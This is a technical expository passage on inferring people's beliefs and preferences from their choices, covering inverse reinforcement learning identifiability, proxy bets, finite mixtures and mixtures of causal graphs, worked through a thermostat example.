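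Plans made in advance can separate the two accounts. While reading the heating bill, the householder decides what to do on the next cold evening. Someone who held the strange belief would plan to turn the dial to 25. Someone who switches models would use the feedback theory to plan on 20, then turn the dial to 25 after coming in from the cold. The observer therefore has to compare how the householder ranks the same conditional plans in both contexts. Even then, a broken plan doesn't prove that the householder has a second world model, because someone who wants more heat when shivering than they had foreseen would break the plan in the same way.

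## Why beliefs and preferences are hard to tell apart

The doctor who changed treatments at 0.625 revealed a belief only because the observer knew how much the doctor valued each cure. Usually an observer knows neither a person's beliefs nor their preferences, and has to infer both from the same choices. If all the choices come from one environment, inferring both is impossible without further assumptions, because any world model fits any pattern of behaviour when paired with a suitable reward function.

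### The soft Bellman equation

The states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor behind the softmax formula make up a *Markov decision process*. It is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The proof concerns one world model at a time, so we can write that model's transition belief simply as $p$.

The formula also needs a way to calculate $V$. Given the Gumbel-distributed private considerations that lead to the softmax rule, Rawat and Rust show that the expected value of the best action in a state is

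$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and two actions worth 1 each, $V$ is 1.69 rather than 1, because the person can take whichever of the two they happen to favour that day. Substituting the definition of $Q$ gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\Big\{\Big[r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]/\sigma\Big\}.$$

The value of each state depends on the values of the states that may follow it, so all the values have to be found together. The equation has exactly one solution.

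The softmax probability can now be written as $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\{[Q(s,a) - V(s)]/\sigma\}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

This formula also works in reverse. Take any choice probabilities $\pi$ that give every action some chance, any transition belief $p$ and any function $V$ whatsoever, and let the formula define $r$. The term in square brackets in the soft Bellman equation then equals $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$, so the right-hand side becomes

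$$\sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{V(s)/\sigma} = V(s),$$

since the probabilities add up to one. The chosen $V$ solves the equation, and nothing else does. It is therefore the value function of a person with reward $r$ and belief $p$, and that person's choices have exactly the probabilities $\pi$.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this when the observer knows the environment's transition probabilities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with establishing the same ambiguity in 2002. The proof does not require $p$ to be true, so it also covers a person whose beliefs are wrong.

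### Every world model fits

The observer has to infer more unknowns than the data can determine. If a room can be cold, mild or warm and the dial has two settings, the choice probabilities supply three numbers, one for each room temperature. The reward function has six unknowns and the transition belief has twelve, so the observer would have to recover eighteen unknowns from three numbers, even with $\beta$ and $\sigma$ given.

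Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives the simplest explanation that always fits. The formula becomes $r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which doesn't contain the transition belief. If a householder chooses a high setting on 70% of cold evenings, this reward function describes someone who enjoys turning the dial up. That person could hold the valve theory, the feedback theory, or the belief that the dial isn't connected to anything.

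Whether behaviour comes from a belief or a preference matters when something changes. Learning from a manual that the thermostat is a switch should stop someone who thought it was a valve and wants heat quickly from overshooting, but it gives someone who just likes turning the dial no reason to stop. Rawat and Rust note more generally that reward functions that imply exactly the same behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour under other transition probabilities.

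Restricting the reward function allows the observer to exclude some world models. Suppose that the householder cares only about how warm the room is, and not about the dial. The formula must then give the same reward for every action in a state, which requires

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a')\big] V(s').$$

If a householder thinks the dial does nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so they would choose both settings equally often. A householder who chooses the high setting 70% of the time can't believe this. They could still hold either the valve theory or the feedback theory, because under both the dial affects how warm the room becomes, and the observer can adjust $V$ to fit their choices.

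### Two householders with one record

In an invented example, Ruth and Sam each choose between a high and an ordinary setting, both when calm and when they urgently want to be warm. With $\sigma = 1$, the log-odds of choosing the high setting equal its advantage in value over the ordinary one. Ruth always uses the valve theory. She values speed at 2 when calm and 4 when the need is urgent, and subtracts 1 for the cost of fuel and 2 for guilt about wasting it. Sam feels no guilt and always values speed at 2, but he uses the feedback theory when calm and the valve theory when the need is urgent.

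| | Ruth, calm | Ruth, urgent | Sam, calm | Sam, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active theory | valve | valve | feedback | valve |
| Value of the extra speed expected | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Fuel cost | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Guilt | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds of a high setting | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Probability of a high setting | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

However many evenings the observer watches, they can't tell Ruth from Sam. They can see that something changes between calm and urgent evenings. If they assume that beliefs stay fixed, they will attribute the change to wants, as in Ruth's case, and if they assume that wants stay fixed, they will attribute it to beliefs, as in Sam's, but the record doesn't favour either assumption.

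If the manual convinced both Ruth and Sam, in every context, that the thermostat is a switch, neither would expect any extra speed from a high setting. Ruth's log-odds would fall to −3, a probability of 0.05, and Sam's would be −1, a probability of 0.27. On urgent evenings the manual would therefore change Ruth's behaviour more than Sam's, although Sam was the one switching theories.

### The same wants in different environments

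Suppose that Ruth and Sam each also have a gas fire whose knob really is a valve, and that they both know this. On a calm evening, Ruth's log-odds of choosing a high setting are still $2 - 1 - 2 = -1$. Sam now expects a high setting to heat the room faster, so his log-odds are $2 - 1 = +1$. Observing their choices with the gas fire over repeated calm evenings will distinguish them, provided that they each give speed, fuel and guilt the same weight as they do with the furnace.

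Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If a person has the same reward function in two environments with known and sufficiently different transition probabilities, their choices determine that function up to an added constant. The formula for $r$ must give the same answer in both environments:

$$\sigma \log \pi^1 + V^1 - \beta_1 P^1 V^1 \;=\; \sigma \log \pi^2 + V^2 - \beta_2 P^2 V^2,$$

where $P^iV^i$ is short for the expected value of the next state in environment $i$. There is one such equation for each state and action, and the only unknowns are the two value functions. In the room with three temperatures and two settings, that makes six equations in six unknowns.

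*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether two environments differ enough. With $n$ states, the observer needs $2n - 1$ independent equations, or five for the room. The number is one less than $2n$ because no choice can reveal the constant. The environments can be identical if the person discounts the future at two known rates, as long as the actions differ enough in their effects. But Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the count of independent equations misleading.

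They also prove that no number of environments is enough if some variable, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. A householder may love or hate snow, but the dial setting doesn't affect whether it snows, so this part of the reward function never affects a choice. An observer who only wants to predict the dial setting can ignore it. Restricting rewards to a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as warmth and fuel, makes identification easier but risks leaving out others, such as guilt.

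In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the observer designs the environments. The behaviour observed in each environment rules out the reward functions under which it would not have been optimal, and a well-chosen next environment rules out many of those that remain. If the observer can impose any transition probabilities, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, reveals everything about the reward except its units and zero point. These don't affect behaviour, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Most observers can only choose from a fixed set of environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms for making that choice, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

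### Known wants and fixed beliefs

Sometimes the observer already knows the reward function, as with a tennis player who wants to win the game, and can solve for beliefs instead. The equation is then

$$\beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a')\big] V(s') = \sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} - \big[r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big].$$

If $\sigma$ is known, so is everything on the right-hand side, but each comparison of two actions yields one number, while a belief assigns a probability to every possible next state. The observer therefore still has to limit the forms that the belief can take. Noise in the choices helps the observer infer the belief. In the simpler setting of *Who is More Bayesian*, where subjects choose between two cages, a subject who never errs reveals only which option looks better, which is consistent with a continuum of beliefs. If the subject's choices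 are noisy, the observer can identify the belief from how often the subject chooses each option, although in practice it is hard to tell large noise from mistaken beliefs.

Economists more often assume they know the person's beliefs and the reward of one action in each state, such as leaving the dial alone. That leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but the estimated rewards are false.

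Another option is to ask people what they believe. *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations* (2014) used smokers' own estimates of their chances of survival in place of estimates from mortality data. Given the same smoking behaviour, they then appeared to care more about their health, and to look further ahead, than they had under the assumption of rational expectations. If a person switches between models, an observer would also have to know that the person used the same model when answering as when acting.

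An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, recover beliefs and wants together from choices alone. Their method for decisions with a final date assumes that neither beliefs nor wants change over time, so only the approach of the end can change behaviour. Imagine a tenant who decides each month whether to pay for work on the furnace, with a lease that ends in May. The tenant's log-odds $\ell_t$ of paying depend on the immediate cost and on what the work is expected to do for the remaining months. Subtracting one month's log-odds from another's removes the immediate cost, and with $\sigma = 1$ it leaves

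$$\ell_t - \ell_{t+1} = \beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,\text{pay}) - p(s' \mid s,\text{don't})\big]\big[V_{t+1}(s') - V_{t+2}(s')\big].$$

The changes in value can also be written in terms of choice probabilities and beliefs. An and colleagues show that enough months of data determine the beliefs, given the discount factor and the distribution of the private considerations.

Without a final date, nothing varies with time, so the method needs another source of variation. An and colleagues use an extra variable that enters the reward linearly. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that this approach requires people to have correct expectations about that variable. Work on competing firms, including two fast-food chains, relies on related restrictions.

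An and colleagues applied their method to American women's decisions about whether to take paid work, with household income divided into low, medium and high. The estimated beliefs were too optimistic about income rising from a low level and too pessimistic about it falling from a high one. In a simulation with accurate beliefs, women with low or medium household incomes worked more and those with high incomes worked less. These conclusions depend on the women having learned nothing about income over the period, because the method attributes every change in behaviour to the horizon.

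### Betting on a proxy

Bets can't separate a person's beliefs from their preferences when money is worth more to them in some states than in others. If a person gives state $s$ probability $\mu(s)$ and values money there according to $u_s$, only the product $\mu(s)u_s$ affects their choices. An observer can halve the probability and double the utility without changing any prediction.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent to an insurance policy that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, it implies a probability of 0.75.

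Tsakas's solution is to have her bet on something else. Suppose that the husband enters a trial in which he has an even chance of getting a drug or a placebo, and nobody tells her which. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which one he took, so her bets about the treatment *given* each outcome reveal her true conditional beliefs. Say that she gives the placebo a probability of 0.4 if he recovers and 0.8 if he doesn't. The two must average to one half, so her overall probability $q$ of recovery satisfies

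$$0.4q + 0.8(1-q) = 0.5,$$

which gives $q = 0.75$. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is $0.4 \times 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.6$. This is what she would believe if there were no trial. Combined with her indifference to the insurance, it implies that money is worth six times as much to her if he recovers.

She must believe the proxy is related to the outcome, and she must have no stake in the proxy once the outcome is known. Tsakas compares this with instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher also replaces an awkward assumption with one that is easier to defend. An earlier version, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), suggests other proxies, such as whether a doctor who predicts recovery is an expert or a charlatan. In a study of thermostats, the proxy could be whether a heating engineer is competent.

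### When the test changes the model

All these methods need some of the person's beliefs or wants to stay put while something else varies, and a person who switches world models can break that condition. "Known dynamics" has to mean dynamics that the person believes in at the moment of choice. Suppose that an observer compares Sam's gas fire with his thermostat on urgent evenings, and assumes that he understands both devices. His log-odds of a high setting are +1 with each. Writing $v$ for the value of speed and $c$ for the cost of fuel, the observer reasons that

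$$\text{gas fire: } v - c = 1, \qquad \text{thermostat: } 0 - c = 1,$$

and concludes that $v = 0$ and $c = -1$. Sam, who values speed at 2 and dislikes a fuel cost of 1, now appears to be indifferent to speed and to enjoy paying for fuel. The equations have exactly one solution, so counting independent equations gives no warning.

The same comparison on calm evenings gives the right answers, 2 and 1. An observer who made both comparisons would notice that they disagree, but could explain this by a change in either what Sam wants or what he believes. Allowing wants to change makes the problem harder. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when rewards vary over time, ambiguity can enter at every step. Existing methods restrict how rewards may change or assume that the number of reward regimes is known. A similar problem arises in travel research.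 According to the review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a reward function learned without some relevant part of the state can end up encoding the traveller's beliefs and constraints.

Observing someone at two discount rates helps separate their beliefs from their preferences only if greater impatience doesn't change their beliefs, but urgency is what makes Sam use the valve theory. The method of An and colleagues would misread a tenant who starts to use the valve theory in the last cold weeks of a lease, because it allows for several types of people with different beliefs but assumes that each person stays the same type throughout. A proxy bet about an engineer's competence, made calmly at the kitchen table, would reveal the theory Sam uses when calm, which may not be the one Sam uses in a hurry.

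### Can simplicity decide?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple explanations does not rule out ones that seem far-fetched, such as Sam enjoying paying for fuel on urgent evenings. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including false beliefs, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person in more environments would add nothing.

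With no limits on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Three explanations are especially cheap. Applied to a householder who turns the dial up, they are that the householder

- wants nothing and turns the dial by reflex,
- wants only to perform the very action they perform, and does so, or
- wants to avoid that action and always does the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be turned into a program for the behaviour by adding a short step that applies the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three simple explanations, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation possible. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation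 also takes only a few lines. The explanation that a person wants something and pursues it competently is therefore about as simple as the explanation that they want the opposite and consistently act against what they want.

They also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because they must include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Even if it is wrong, the sensible explanation is only about as simple as the simplest ones, so simplicity still can't pick it out.

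Several replies try to fix the measure of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because acting by reflex takes no extra time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each overly simple explanation has at least one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one can use one overly simple explanation in some situations and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. Their result does depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest to write. They dismiss such languages as unreasonable but concede that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

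Another reply is that apparent biases are the best use of limited computing power, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach is extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

The assumptions used to infer world models already rule out many planners. Someone who follows the softmax rule does not act by reflex or systematically choose what looks worse to them. But the assumptions still allow the second simple explanation, the dial lover, for whom $V$ is zero and beliefs are irrelevant. They also allow reversed preferences if beliefs are reversed too. A householder who wants to be cold and thinks that turning the dial up cools the house behaves like one who wants to be warm and understands the dial.

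Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of behaviour can supply these assumptions. People often agree about each other's wants and lapses, so they must already share some. In the paper's example, a poker player, Alice, calls with a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win the money and believe, from the odds of the cards, that her hand is better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These wants are opposites, but either one, combined with the matching belief, leads her to call. An observer could tell which explanation is right from the steps in her reasoning, if they could read those steps and knew what each one stood for. In practice people would watch her on other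 occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but they would need normative assumptions to interpret those choices too.

### Working without a unique answer

The 2026 survey by Rawat and Rust finds that economics and machine learning still rely on strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs, many of which are hard to verify. Recent methods that learn rewards without an explicit model of the environment still implicitly assume that people's expectations are correct. Rawat and Rust also find little work on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from mistaken beliefs. They are more hopeful about prediction, because some questions about behaviour under new conditions have the same answer for every combination of beliefs and preferences that fits the data.

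Where the answers differ, an observer can keep all the candidates and plan for the worst case. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across the reward functions that fit the data, and reporting that loss as a measure of how uninformative the data are. The idea extends to beliefs. If Ruth and Sam were the only candidates, the safest prediction of how often the householder will choose a high setting on urgent evenings after reading the manual would be 0.16, halfway between 0.05 and 0.27, with a possible error of up to 0.11. If the householder might also be a dial lover, who would still choose it at a rate of 0.73, the safest prediction becomes 0.39, with a possible error of up to 0.34.

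## When a mixture of models can be taken apart

An observer who compares Ruth with Sam knows which evenings were calm and which were urgent. Without that knowledge, the observer has only one set of choices and must work out whether several models produced it and what behaviour goes with each. Statisticians call such a set a *finite mixture*. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) recounts a classic example from 1894, when Karl Pearson modelled a population of crabs as a blend of two bell curves, which suggested two hidden subpopulations. Pearson needed only one measurement of each crab because he assumed the shape of the curves. A yes-or-no choice has no shape to assume, so the observer needs several choices made under the same model.

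### Two choices, then three

Suppose that a householder sets the dial high on half of all cold evenings. They might have one world model that makes the high setting an even bet. Or they might have two, each active half the time, and choose the high setting with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. If the model is a fresh draw each evening, one choice per evening can't separate these cases. But suppose that the householder comes home twice in an evening, before and after an errand, and uses the same model both times. The probability that both settings are high is

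$$\text{one model: } 0.5^2 = 0.25, \qquad \text{two models: } \tfrac12(0.9^2) + \tfrac12(0.1^2) = 0.41.$$

With two models, a first high setting makes it more likely that the 0.9 model is active, so a second high setting is also more likely.

We can infer from the figure of 0.41 that there is a mixture, but not which one. The figure also fits a householder who uses one model on 60% of evenings, with a 0.83 probability of a high setting at each homecoming, and another on the rest, with a probability of 0.01. A third homecoming would help only slightly to tell the two mixtures apart, because the probability that all three settings are high is 0.365 under the first and 0.339 under the second.

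More generally, the choices can be of different kinds, and each model gives each choice its own probability. With two models and $T$ yes-or-no choices, the unknowns are $2T$ probabilities and the share of evenings on which the first model is active. The data give the frequencies of $2^T$ patterns of answers, of which $2^T - 1$ are independent because the frequencies add up to one.

| Choices per evening | Unknowns, $2T+1$ | Free probabilities, $2^T-1$ |
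|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

The statisticians Hall and Zhou proved in 2003 that two models can be identified from three choices but not from two, according to Kasahara and Shimotsu's *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006).

The seven equations can be solved by hand. Take three responses on a winter evening: setting the dial high on coming in, turning it up when the weather gets colder, and leaving a warm lamp beside the thermostat. Let $\pi$ be the share of evenings on which the valve theory is active, and let $d_j$ be how much more probable response $j$ is under the valve theory than under the feedback theory. If the responses are unrelated once the theory is fixed, their covariances, which measure how far they tend to occur together, are

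$$C_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_j d_k, \qquad C_{123} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,d_1 d_2 d_3,$$

where $C_{123}$ is the average product of all three responses' deviations from their usual rates. Dividing gives

$$\frac{C_{12}C_{13}}{C_{23}} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_1^2, \qquad \frac{C_{123}^2}{C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

In an invented record, the three responses occur on 22%, 40% and 50% of evenings, with $C_{12} = C_{13} = 0.048$, $C_{23} = 0.04$ and $C_{123} = 0.0144$. The last ratio is then 2.25, so $\pi$ is 0.2 or 0.8. Taking 0.2 gives $d_1 = 0.6$, and the householder chooses a high setting with probability 0.7 under one theory and 0.1 under the other. Taking 0.8 only swaps the names of the two theories. No data of this kind can remove that ambiguity, so the theorems guarantee recovery only "up to labels". To identify one component as the valve theory, the observer has to look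 at what each component does.

The first two responses alone would give the observer only their probabilities, 0.22 and 0.40, and their covariance, 0.048. Those numbers also fit two theories that are each active half the time, with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.02 for the first response and 0.64 and 0.16 for the second. A third response on which the theories agree, such as the setting on a mild evening, would add nothing, because its covariances with the others would be zero. Even with a third response on which they differ, 100 evenings of data would be too few, because chance typically moves the estimate of $C_{123}$ by about 0.01, which is most of its true value.

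### More than two models

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extend the argument to any number of models, $r$, using a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. The observer needs three *views*, each a choice or a group of choices, that are independent of one another once the model is fixed. For each view $j$, let $I_j$ be the largest number such that, in any set of $I_j$ models, no model's choice probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. The data determine everything up to labels if

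$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2.$$

For two models and three yes-or-no choices, each $I_j$ is 2 if the models disagree about every choice, so the condition is met because $6 \ge 6$. For three models the right-hand side is 8, but the left-hand side is still at most 6 because a yes-or-no choice cannot have an $I_j$ above 2. The observer can get round this by grouping several choices into one view. Allman and colleagues prove that $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ yes-or-no choices are enough for $r$ models, which means five choices for three or four models and seven for five to eight. This result holds "generically", meaning that the exceptions, such as two models that happen to coincide, make up a vanishingly small part of the possibilities.

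Counting unknowns is not a safe substitute for the theorem, because a mixture can have fewer unknowns than there are free probabilities and still not be recoverable from the data. With three models and four yes-or-no choices, there are 14 unknowns and 15 free probabilities. But Allman and colleagues, citing earlier work by the statistician Leo Goodman, point out that the patterns such mixtures can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many mixtures fit the same data.

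### Models that last and models drawn afresh

The householder's errand helped because the observer knew that one model lasted all evening. Suppose now that there is one choice each evening and that regimes begin and end unseen. If the householder leaves either of the two original models with probability $a$ from one evening to the next, the probability of two high settings in a row is

$$0.25 + 0.16\,(1-2a).$$

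This probability is 0.378 if models usually last ($a = 0.1$) and 0.122 if they usually alternate ($a = 0.9$). In both cases the observer can tell that something is switching. At $a = 0.5$ it is exactly 0.25, and every longer pattern is also as probable as it would be if the householder had one model and tossed a coin.

If a person picks a model afresh for each choice, the switching therefore looks like noise. Suppose that on each cold evening a householder is equally likely to use the valve theory, under which they choose the high setting with probability 0.7, or the feedback theory, under which they choose it with probability 0.1. They will choose the high setting on 40% of cold evenings. An observer who fits a single softmax rule would conclude that they value it about $0.41\sigma$ less than the ordinary setting, but they value it $0.85\sigma$ more when they use the valve theory and $2.2\sigma$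 less when they use the feedback theory.

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013) prove in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines a hidden Markov model, up to labels, if the observer knows the number of regimes, no regime's distribution of observations is a weighted sum of the others', and the matrix of switching probabilities has full rank. With two regimes, which the person leaves with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the matrix has full rank unless $a + b = 1$, in which case the next regime doesn't depend on the current one. The proof treats the three observations as separate views of the middle regime, since they are independent once that regime is fixed. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) adds that the distribution of fewer than three consecutive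 observations is not enough.

With a yes-or-no choice, the second condition can't hold for more than two regimes, but longer stretches of choices make up for this. Allman and colleagues show that $2r-1$ consecutive choices generically suffice for $r$ regimes, so eleven are enough for six. If the dial has three settings instead of two, five consecutive choices are enough for six regimes.

All these results assume that the number of regimes is known. *Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models* (2016) covers how to estimate that number, and finds that several earlier methods worked only if the researcher set an upper limit on it in advance.

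### When one choice affects the next

A hidden Markov model of this kind treats the choices within a regime as independent of one another. But turning the dial up warms the room, which affects the next choice. An observer who ignored the room's temperature might mistake this dependence for a hidden change of regime.

Recording the temperature turns the difficulty into an advantage. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) studies people of several hidden types whose choices respond to a changing, recorded state. Each sequence of states gives the observer another set of equations. Three periods are enough if the state takes at least as many values as there are types, if the types respond to it differently enough, and if the state changes in the same way whatever a person's type. A householder meets the last condition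 automatically, because the furnace works the same way whichever theory they hold.

If a choice also depends directly on the previous one, as with habit, Kasahara and Shimotsu need six periods of data. They keep only the records in which the first, third and fifth choices were all the same. In those records, the second, fourth and sixth choices are independent given the person's type, so they provide three views of it.

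Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in this argument. The observer learns how the types behave after a high setting and, separately, how they behave after an ordinary one, but not which behaviours belong to the same type. In one of their simulations, translated to the dial, one type chooses a high setting with probability 0.8 after an ordinary one and 0.3 after a high one, so it tends to alternate. The other type has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, so it tends to repeat itself. If the observer pairs these probabilities wrongly, they describe one type that usually chooses the high setting and one that usually chooses the ordinary one.

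Higgins and Jochmans solve this with only four periods, by using moves between settings to match the lists. The types must differ enough, and at least one setting must be connected to all the others by moves that every type sometimes makes. Under these conditions the observer also learns the number of types. It equals the rank of a table of first choices against third choices, for a given second choice. A dial with two settings gives a table with two rows, so the observer can't find more than two types in four periods.

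In these models, each person's type never changes. This assumption is still usual. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) gives each individual a permanent type and requires six periods, and *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) draws each market's type once at the start. An observer of one householder can still use the theorems by treating each evening as a separate "person", provided that one model lasts the whole evening and the householder makes enough choices that evening. Higgins and Jochmans also discuss a 2012 result by Hu and Shum that lets the type change over time. It requires exactly as many observable options as types, and outside knowledge of how the types rank, for example that one type always chooses higher settings on average.

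### Mixtures of causal graphs

An observer might learn more from the householder's predictions than from their choices. The observer could hand the householder a stack of forms, each listing a dial setting and a thermometer reading, and have them predict how much heat the furnace will produce and how warm the room will be in an hour. If the householder uses the valve theory for some forms and the feedback theory for others, the observer doesn't know which theory was used for which form. Geneticists face the same problem when they pool cells from several subtypes of a disease, because genes may affect one another differently in each subtype.

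Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020), in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*, prove that a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs recovers a *union graph* from data pooled from a mixture of such graphs. The union graph combines the arrows of all the component graphs, though some arrows may have no definite direction. A double-headed arrow marks two variables whose mechanisms both differ between components. The proof assumes that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graphs, and that one ordering of the variables fits all the component graphs.

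This would be misleading for the thermostat, because the observer would take the person for an ordinary feedback user. The feedback graph already contains every arrow in the valve graph, so the union of the two is the feedback graph. Only the furnace's heat has a different equation in the two theories, so there is no second variable that a double-headed arrow could connect it to.

Pooling can also create links that no component contains. Suppose the forms ask whether the bill will be high and whether the house will warm up quickly, and the householder sees no connection between the two under either theory. The householder answers yes to each question with probability 0.8 under the valve theory and 0.2 under the feedback theory. If each theory is active half the time, both answers are yes on 34% of the forms, rather than the 25% expected if the answers were unrelated. *Interventional Causal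 Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (Varici, Katz and colleagues, 2024) studies such "emergent" pairs, which can be distinguished from real arrows by interventions but not by passive data. If a variable has n direct causes across the components, an experimenter must be able to intervene on n + 1 variables at once to find them all. Even then, the experimenter learns only that each arrow exists in some component. Without further assumptions, no set of interventions reveals which arrows belong together.

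Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference Despite Limited Global Confounding via Mixture Models*, recover whole components, but they start from a known graph and infer each component's probabilities on it. Their algorithm holds the neighbours of certain variables fixed, so that those variables become independent within each component, and then solves the same problem as for repeated choices. It does this many times and has to match the components' labels between runs. The components must be distinct, and the graph must be sparse and large. For two components and a graph in which each yes-or-no variable has at most two links, the general guarantee requires 243 variables, though six are enough if the graph is a simple chain. The number of components must also be limited, because a mixture of $2^n$ components can fit any data on $n$ yes-or-no variables.

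Assumptions about shape help here, as they helped Pearson. For linear equations with bell-shaped noise of equal variance, Varambally, Ma and Yu (2024), in *Discovering Mixtures of Structural Causal Models from Time Series Data*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the mixture. For two variables without delayed effects, it requires only that the components have different equations. For other kinds of causal model, they prove that it is enough for each component to have some possible observation that it accounts for better than all the others combined. A single choice in a cold house meets that condition, because a high setting is more probable under the valve theory (0.7 against 0.1) and an ordinary one is more probable under the feedback theory (0.9 against 0.3). But a single choice can't reveal two unknown models, because the theorem only guarantees that the share of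 each model can be identified when the list of models is already fixed.

*Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) shows how to separate a mixture whose components are all versions of one linear model, each with at most one altered equation. The two thermostat theories also differ in one equation, but the feedback theory's on-off rule isn't linear, so the paper's proof doesn't cover them. The method needs more data when the alteration is smaller.

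In simulations, algorithms can do well with modest amounts of data. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) reports tests on sets of 100 records of 20 variables, produced by two equally common graphs. The new method sorted the records and recovered the graphs about as well as if it had been told which graph produced each record, while a method that looked for one graph could not describe the data. Varambally and colleagues found that an algorithm can sort data well without learning much about the graphs. On gene data from five networks, their algorithm put 96% of the series in the right group but scored only 0.58 at finding the networks' links, where 0.5 is chance. An observer could likewise know when a householder changes models but have little idea what the models contain. Their algorithm also found two similar graphs when it was allowed two but a single graph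 had produced all the data.

### From patterns of choice back to beliefs

People use a world model to plan their choices, but planning also depends on what they want and discards much of the model's detail. The theorems on repeated choices therefore recover a set of *policies* rather than world models. Each policy gives the probability of every action in every state, and there can be fewer or more policies than world models.

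An observer can recover less about a mixture when different models lead to the same choices. Two of Ellis and Thysen's doctors prescribe alike whatever data they see, although one doctor's model includes tangles as an intermediate step between plaque and health. If one doctor switched between those two models, the observer would find a single policy and couldn't learn how often the doctor used each model, because any split of their combined share would produce the same behaviour.

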